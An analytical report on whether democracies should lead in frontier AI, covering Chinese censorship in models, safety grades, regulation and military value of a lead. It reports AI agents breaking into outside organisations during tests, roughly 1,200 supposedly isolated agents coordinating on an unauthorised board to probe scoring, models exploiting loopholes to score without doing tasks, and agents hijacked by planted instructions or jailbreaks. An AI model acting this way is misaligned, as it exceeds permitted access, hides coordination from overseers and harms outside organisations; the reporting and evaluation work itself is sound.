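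Frontier AI would matter more for the abilities Amodei fears. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with a government. He also expects it to design better drones and build them faster. These are predictions, and most would require far more capable systems than Chinese police have used so far.

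The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Amodei on this in a 2026 interview, doubting that staying in power takes much intelligence. He imagined a North Korea whose AI is much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep the regime going. If he is right, a regime is secure once its AI reaches a certain level, however far ahead American AI is.

### Whether building AI elsewhere prevents repression

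Patel thinks a democratic lead only postpones the problem. Even the lead in Anthropic's good scenario would be a short wait for an autocrat who plans to rule for decades. The wait may be even shorter, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and an interior ministry can download them.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a government needs chips as well as weights to run a model, and that following 1.4 billion people with a capable model would take a great many chips. Export controls could therefore limit how much a government can use AI it already has. This is a better argument about limiting repression than the argument that democracies should build frontier AI first, and it would apply equally to data centres in the Gulf. Amodei admits that governments there could seize the data centres on their territory, although this worries him less than China does.

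They can also argue that a delay is worth having if democracies use it. Amodei told Patel that he expects AI to spread to all governments eventually, and that he wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position "when the rules of the road are set". On this view, the value of the lead depends on whether an agreement is reached before it runs out.

Amodei accepts that a democratic lead in AI would not free anyone by itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a world where several powers hold each other in check but each can still repress its own population. To protect people in China, as well as protecting democracies from China, the coalition has to do more than stay ahead.

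Amodei suggests that democracies give AI to their intelligence services, partly to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Autocracies would likely respond by tightening control. Chinese police bought facial recognition after local unrest, and other autocracies bought Chinese surveillance AI in years when they faced protests. That unrest was domestic, so it is only indirect evidence of how autocracies would respond to foreign pressure, but a government that suspects foreign spies of stirring up its citizens has good reason to watch those citizens more closely. Amodei himself made a related point to Patel, saying that if democracies vowed to overthrow every authoritarian government, those governments would take steps now that could lead to instability.

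### How AI could weaken an autocrat

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. These states rule by threatening people, but they cannot imprison or intimidate software, so an autonomous AI agent could break the law or undermine the regime undeterred. AI that does people's jobs would also leave the regime with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens.

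The part about punishment applies only to AI that acts on its own and against its owner's wishes, not to tools such as face-matching programs. If developers lose control of more capable systems, autocrats would be in danger, but so would everyone else. The part about unemployment depends on timing, because angry citizens threaten a government much less once machines can replace the conscripts it sends to face them. If AI replaces office workers years before it replaces soldiers, which seems quite possible, autocracies could be vulnerable in the years between.

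Rulers who rely on AI might also mislead themselves. People who know that a machine is scoring them learn to say what scores well, and local officials learn which figures please the central government. A model trained on censored text and flattering reports could give the ruler no warning of unrest until protests had begun. But frightened subordinates have always misled dictators, and AI could reduce this problem, because software that reads private conversations doesn't depend on officials to report the public mood honestly.

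Citizens could use AI too. Amodei asked in the interview whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have an AI model that defends them from surveillance, and whether the technology might have a "dissolving effect on authoritarian structures". He admitted that people had hoped for the same from social media and the internet, and were wrong. A government that blocks websites can also block foreign AI services and license only models that it censors. A model running on somebody's own computer would be harder to block, but it would have to be open-weight, and Anthropic has reservations about releasing powerful models that way.

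### Bargaining for political reform

In the 2024 essay that set out the entente strategy, Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". So he wanted countries that took the coalition's benefits to support a strategy to promote democracy in return.

The political analyst Anders Corr supports this approach and applies it to China in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025). Corr would first offer Beijing AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr also thinks the benefits might be so large that autocracies would lift their censorship voluntarily.

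Beijing can see that the second step of this plan is its own removal, so it has little reason to agree to the first. Aschenbrenner's version of the bargain avoids this problem by offering China non-interference, but it gives up on reform. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes proposals that guarantee non-interference while "potentially promoting democratic reform", but no ruler could rely on that guarantee.

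Patel pressed Amodei on a related passage in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Patel took this to mean that the Chinese Communist Party would have to go. Amodei answered that he had been exploring a stronger view than his own, and that he believes democracies should check authoritarian governments and limit their power.

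Amodei's terms for joining the coalition are now milder. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. He does not list free elections among the conditions. An autocrat could agree to these terms more easily, but could also cheat more easily, because outsiders would have to find out how his security services use their software.

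It is also unclear how much the coalition could withhold. Amodei told Patel that democracies could sell AI-discovered cures to authoritarian countries while refusing them chips and data centres. This would be humane, but the coalition would give up one of the best incentives it can offer. Patel would share more. He thinks the West was right to engage with China in the 1970s and 1980s because more than a billion people became much better off, even though the country stayed authoritarian. Amodei replied that powerful AI will make growth easy but political freedom will remain hard to achieve, so policy should concentrate on freedom.

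Both men agree that trade did not liberalise China. But that trade came with few political conditions, so its failure is weak evidence against a bargain that has them. The European Union did get central European countries to reform in return for membership. Most of their governments already wanted to be democracies, though, and after Hungary joined, the Union could not stop its government from weakening the courts and the press.

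## Whether a model's country of origin shapes its values and its safety

Anthropic's claim that political systems shape the AI built within them is a version of the third premise, that where AI is developed decides the rules. A government can shape a model in at least three ways. It can dictate what the model may say. It can affect how carefully the developer tests the model and guards against misuse, although money and competition affect this too. It can also subject the developer to other laws. Arguments for democratic AI often treat these influences as one. For example, the American government's evaluation of DeepSeek lists censorship alongside weak security and high running costs.

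### Censorship and political slant

A company must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, writes in its survey *2024 in Review* that the process "resembles a licensing regime" and covers content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The underlying rules, from 2023, require developers to uphold "core socialist values". Under the accompanying technical standard, each developer compiles questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a study from July 2026 that found political requirements spreading through Chinese technical standards for generative AI. When a Chinese company reports that its model passed a safety test, the test may therefore have included political topics such as Tiananmen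 Square.

American developers face nothing comparable. The closest is an order Trump signed in July 2025, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's idea of ideological neutrality. A company whose model falls short may lose government contracts but can still sell it to everyone else.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, has measured how much of the Chinese censorship reaches users. It asks each model questions in several languages and calculates what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agree with. In the September 2025 results, DeepSeek V3.1 matched the talking points 12% of the time in Chinese and 5% in English, while American models scored 2 to 3%, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.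 Three months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Kimi, made by another Chinese company, Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, much the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, and with 7% in English. It showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. The two rounds of results are not comparable because CAISI had expanded its set of questions between them.

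The registration rules cover services for the public inside China, which may be why the slant is so much weaker in other languages. Censors have also filtered Chinese-language training text, so a model could pick up some of the slant without anyone adding it deliberately. *Analysis of LLM Bias* found this difference between languages in DeepSeek-R1 too, with the most propaganda in simplified Chinese answers and almost none in English ones.

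CAISI checks models' answers only for the Chinese government's talking points, so a model that repeated the US government's position on every question would score very well. The scores therefore cannot show that American models are neutral.

### Whether retraining removes the slant

In February 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 and published a version meant to answer questions on about 300 topics that Beijing censors.

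*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the AI company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave both models 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT had wondered whether the censorship would carry over through "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but found no sign of this.

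The test covered only one pair of models. CTGT also sells distilled models, so it has an interest in reassuring customers about distillation. It had built the student for financial reasoning, and if the training data were mostly about options pricing, they would have contained few censored answers for the student to copy. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about history might copy more of the censorship.

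A company that downloads the weights can apparently remove censorship by retraining the model and checking the results, but someone using the developer's own app in Chinese cannot. Retraining can also remove safeguards against misuse, which is a much bigger worry about open weights than censorship. American officials also fear hidden backdoors that would send users' data to China, but Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

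### Anthropic's two figures on safety

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful, saying that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025 and that none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both figures are widely quoted, but Anthropic is their only source until someone repeats the count. Few companies anywhere had formal safety plans at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published a framework for testing and reducing the risks of frontier models, more than double the number a year earlier.

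NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The American reference models responded to 8%. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

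CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. The Commerce Secretary introduced these results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the department for months. Politics may therefore affect what CAISI publishes and when. This is no reason to think CAISI fabricated the numbers, and its later reports include findings favorable to Chinese companies.

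NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model from the company formerly called Zhipu. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It withstood NIST's custom-built attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused NIST's practical tasks in building attacks on software, and it answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

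CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters the companies add to their services, but tested the American models with their filters on. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with the models, though a less fair test of how careful the companies are, since a criminal can download the Chinese models but has to use the American ones through the companies' services.

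### How the laboratories compare

The most recent independent safety grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on practices ranging from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection.

| Company | Based in | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
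| OpenAI | United States | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (American-owned) | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The five American-owned companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is larger. The company with the worst score is based in France, which scores well above the United States on V-Dem's index. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

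The index favours companies that publish a lot and answer the institute's questionnaire. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer it. The index also gives credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Tegmark, who opposes the entente strategy, is the institute's president. None of this obviously favours Chinese companies over American ones, but the scores partly measure openness and agreement with the institute.

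Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One of its measures is how often a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were open-weight models from Nvidia, and the rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%. On hidden malicious instructions, two other Google models did best, at under 3%, and an open-weight Nvidia model did worst, at 94.3%. So Google, in one country and under one set of laws, makes some of the best-behaved models on one test and some of the worst on another.

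In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that closely resembled those developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek did not sign when the industry renewed the commitments the following summer. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also described compliance elsewhere as patchy. The Future of Life Institute reports that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold.

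Chinese practice shows signs of improving. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found that risk scores for the DeepSeek, Alibaba Qwen and MiniMax model families spiked early and then declined, while those for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's new Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had reported that Kimi had curbed its help with such work, that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Outsiders have not yet shown whether these steps work.

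### When American agents broke into other people's systems

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Within two months, the two companies at the top of its table had admitted that their agents had broken into outside organisations.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised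 board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

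These incidents do not show that Chinese laboratories are safer. American companies have the most capable agents and test them on hacking, which gives them more opportunities for this kind of accident. A company will also appear to have fewer problems if it tests less or does not report what it finds. All three Chinese companies in the index got an F for assessing risks, so they would probably not contain a similar agent any better.

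The incidents do show that being based in a democracy and having the best published safety plans in the industry did not keep these agents under control. For several days in July, OpenAI did not know that its own system was responsible for an attack, yet Anthropic's argument about who is first to get a dangerous capability assumes that the developer decides how it is used. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), which considers the attack alongside the release of the Chinese model, criticises discussion from Beijing to Washington for fixating on who is winning the race and by how much.

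The political system made more difference afterwards. OpenAI and two outside groups published reports naming the company and describing what had gone wrong, and a senator opened an investigation. In China, a research academy under the industry ministry has run safety tests that found high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the published results are anonymous, so customers cannot tell which companies to avoid and journalists cannot tell which to question.

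### What the law requires

China has more binding law on AI than the United States has at federal level, but the two governments have mostly regulated different things.

| Jurisdiction | Before release | Political content | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration and testing of public services | Binding rules | Mainly voluntary standards |
| European Union | Notice to the Commission for the most capable models | No comparable rules | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
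| United States, federal | No general requirement | A condition of federal purchases | No general law |
| California | No approval needed | No comparable rules | Published safety plan and incident reports |
| New York, from January 2027 | Registration of large developers | No comparable rules | Safety plan and incident reports |

Besides registration, China requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that such rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. The government has also moved beyond censorship. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe draft rules against addiction and psychological harm from AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version bans companies from offering minors a virtual partner.

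Beijing has preferred to address the risks of frontier models through guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after the 2023 rules, the internet regulator avoided new binding laws and worked through a standards committee. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal duties (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). The regulator has since flagged loss of control and biological risks, and scholars have drafted general AI laws, but neither the warnings nor the drafts bind developers.

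The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the dangers that Anthropic writes about. Since August 2025, it has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An amendment in July 2026 postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so a model can be subject to democratic law even if its developer is not in a democracy. Mistral, which is subject to the Act, still did not receive a good grade for safety.

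Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Congress has passed no equivalent, and the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary.

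The federal government can still intervene forcefully. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. An American company may therefore need the government's consent to keep selling a model, even though no law requires it to ask before releasing one.

### Which differences are political

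If a political system causes a difference between models, models made in the same country should share it, and models made under other systems mostly should not. Censorship fits this pattern well. Models from the rival companies DeepSeek and Moonshot repeat about the same share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, and a Chinese law explains the similarity.

Safety practice doesn't closely follow country of origin. Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same federal law but are at opposite ends of the safety scores for American companies. Resources probably account for some of the gap between countries, since a Chinese laboratory with a fraction of an American one's compute has less to spare for testing. Results also depend on when a model is tested. In September 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's agents very easy to hijack, but by the following July it was testing a Chinese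 model that no public attack could hijack, although China's political system had not changed in the meantime.

Part of the Chinese shortfall does look political, though. The *AI Safety Index* attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership, and it criticises leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Companies that do this will be only about as safe as the government requires, and so far Beijing has given much firmer instructions about speech than about biological weapons. It could change that quickly by adding weapons questions to the registration test, which Washington has no equivalent of, because every company with a public chatbot in China would have to deal with them. But the test covers only services inside China, so it would do little about copies of the weights that people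 run elsewhere.

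## What a lead is worth to national security

Many supporters of democratic AI would want the United States to stay ahead even if Chinese models were as honest and as safe as American ones, because they expect frontier AI to bring military power. How much power it would bring is disputed, and the security argument comes in at least three strengths:

- AI is a useful military input. Better models help armed forces sort intelligence, choose targets, steer drones and manage supplies. The country with the better models has an edge, as it would with better radar, but it can still lose.
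- A lead gives temporary first access to dangerous capabilities. Whoever first has a model that can break into computers or design a pathogen gets some months to prepare defences, or to attack, before others catch up.
- A large enough lead is decisive. Its owner could defeat or coerce any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He suggests that a country without such AI, or even one three years behind, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

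That claim depends on several assumptions. AI would have to improve so fast that a three-year lead created a gap that once took centuries to develop. The leading country would need enough chips to run its 100 million geniuses, and enough factories and raw materials to build what they designed. The other side's existing weapons, above all its nuclear weapons, would have to stop mattering. Three years is also about five times the average American lead since 2023, which is seven months, and longer than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic asks for. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, as Aschenbrenner expects, a much shorter lead might be enough. Otherwise, the comparison with swordsmen is little help in judging what a seven-month lead is worth.

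Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics are left out of the calculation. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to override all of those, nobody should assume the United States would still control it.

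### What first access to Claude Mythos Preview was worth

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The company gave it to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, rather than selling it openly, so they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. This is the best example so far for measuring what some months of first access are worth.

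*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software by 22 May. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, and Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the model had found. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

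Government tests give some reason to doubt that last claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 narrow hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had found Mythos to be a step up from earlier frontier models. But carrying out a simulated attack is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in real code, so Schneier and AISI could both be right.

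Another American company, OpenAI, caught up quickly. Its GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. By 4 June, less than two months after the Mythos announcement, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) had said that open models might soon reach the level of Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5.

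Chinese models are further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, counting from early April, an open-weight model would match Mythos between early August and early November 2026.

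Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not caught up with the leading American models by July. British and American testers tried it on 41 vulnerabilities from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it scored far below the American models' average of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Mythos probably gave American defenders a lead of about four to seven months over Chinese developers. About two months in, they had a very long list of holes and had repaired few of them. A longer lead would help only if people kept patching, and funding the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software might help as much. Patching also carries a risk because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the hole, then target anyone who hasn't updated. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber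 performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time as the gap narrows.

An attacker would gain more than a defender from the same months of lead, because the attacker needs only a few useful flaws, not all 10,000, and doesn't have to wait for anyone to install a patch. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, as in Anthropic's example, the damage could therefore have been much larger than the benefit to American defenders so far. But American agencies could also have used their own head start to attack.

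Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that advanced Chinese models threaten American security however far ahead American models are. In a report summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), he says policymakers should measure the risks in absolute terms rather than by the size of the lead. For example, a criminal with a capable open-weight model can shut down a hospital's computers even if an American company has a better model, which helps only if somebody has used it to secure the hospital.

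### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Slow patching is one instance of a general problem, which is that technology can be slow to spread. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied this problem across two centuries of history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, through their whole economies, and that inventing them or dominating the newest industry matters much less.

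In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could make them work. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

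In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe made a related argument about armies. They pointed out that electricity changed warfare over decades, through factories, communications and training as well as particular weapons. If AI is similar, the army with the best model in 2027 might gain little from it for years.

AI might spread faster than electricity did, since it is software and can do some of the engineering needed to install it. Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI system that could redesign a factory and write all its software would reduce the need for trained engineers, though people would still have to build the factory.

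China's government is prioritizing AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. According to official Chinese statistics, 515 million people, over a third of the population, were using generative AI in June 2025. Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

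These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The target may not be met, people who chat with an AI model may not be using it productively, and most industrial robots don't run on frontier AI. Ding himself found in a 2023 article that China ranked much lower on spreading new technology than on inventing it.

The Chinese armed forces are buying AI too. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners included many private companies and universities as well as the old state arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models. Tenders show what officers want, which may not be what they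 get or what works in a war. But the Chinese armed forces can evidently start adopting AI with models that are free to download, even though those models trail the American frontier.

Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins accept much of this and still defend the lead. Both worked on AI in the Biden White House, where Buchanan was special adviser, and took part in the decisions on chip controls, so they are defending their own policy. In *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), they argue that AI may soon outperform people at almost every cognitive task and that democracies must not come second. But they say that inventing AI is only the first part of the struggle, and that democracies are so far failing at the second, deploying it. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* also covers how America could win at the frontier and still lose a war.

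Their best reply to Ding is that an army cannot adopt a capability that nobody on its side has. In peacetime trade, it matters little who invented something first, because latecomers can buy or copy it. But a government would not sell its enemy the model that runs its cyberattacks. How much an army can gain from adoption is therefore limited by what its own side has invented. Buchanan wants the United States to work on both invention and adoption. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* reports that he also wants to build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety.

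Researchers close to the defence establishment now treat whether better AI leads to greater power as an open question. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, describes how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI emerges. A RAND study examines when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance and when the gains would be temporary.

### Nuclear weapons and limited wars

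James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the most careful case that a lead in AI would not bring a decisive advantage, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts with North Korea. The United States has a far larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea or make it disarm. Before nuclear weapons, a country that poor would have been helpless without a powerful ally. Now it needs only enough well-hidden warheads to retaliate after an attack.

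Fearon argues that AI could change this only by destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before any were launched, or by stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would require finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store of weapons, and destroying them all at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could multiply decoys, or choose at random where to move its launchers, which no intelligence could predict without seeing the result. A cyberattack on the command system might work for a while, but the defender can keep the most important parts off any network, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered.

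A perfect defence would be even harder. Missiles can change course in flight, and attackers can send more of them or mix in decoys. Even if a defence stopped every missile, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's country in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash a country's leaders. He thinks that anyone who assumes AI could have any power physics permits can no longer discuss policy sensibly, and that racing for such powers would make no sense because people couldn't trust even their own government with them. Supporters of the decisive version may reply that he is assuming limits on minds far better than his own. But his case rests less on limits to intelligence than on missing information and untested machinery, which would also hinder a superintelligence.

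Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival, but countries also fight over many things that matter less to them. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take or hold less vital territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions the possibility that China would try to knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A side that could disable its opponent's communications while protecting its own might gain a great deal in the short run. So his criticism doesn't refute the more modest argument that AI is militarily useful. He expects better targeting to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground.

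Technology also decides fewer wars than people expect. The United States had far better weapons than North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost to both, because its opponents cared more about the outcome and were prepared to fight longer. In most wars, at least one side holds back much of its strength. Technology would matter more in a war over Taiwan than it did in Vietnam or Afghanistan, because the early fighting would be mostly with ships, aircraft and missiles, but the result could still depend on how much each side was willing to lose.

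### Whether a rival would let a decisive lead stand

China would have a strong motive to prevent a decisive American lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this motive. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Schmidt has invested in AI and military technology, and Wang's company sold to AI developers and the Pentagon.

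They argue that if the United States came close to superintelligence, China would face two bad outcomes. The Americans might keep control of it and dominate China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. In both cases China would do better to stop the project. It could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally attack power stations or data centres openly. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. On this reasoning, neither country would make an all-out bid for dominance, because each would expect the other to sabotage it.

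The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all at RAND, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, so it can wait until it has been attacked, but a saboteur has to guess how close the rival's project is to success and act before then. Sabotage might also achieve little, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. An open attack on American soil could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

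The timing is hard to guess. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough for such deterrence to be safe. Governments can count data centres by satellite but can't detect a better algorithm that way. They could miss a breakthrough, or bomb a project that was years from success.

China might also prefer not to attack. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing could be content to come second as a "fast follower". It would let the Americans pay for the early research, steal what it could and count on using the technology better than they did. Sabotage would then leave it with fewer ideas to take. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

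Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more here than what it can do. If Fearon is right and Beijing agrees with him, China has little reason to bomb a data centre, because its missiles will still deter an invasion. But if Beijing believes American claims of decisive advantage, it has a reason to bomb one even if those claims are wrong. Amodei's image of Marines and swordsmen may therefore be somewhat dangerous whether or not it is accurate.

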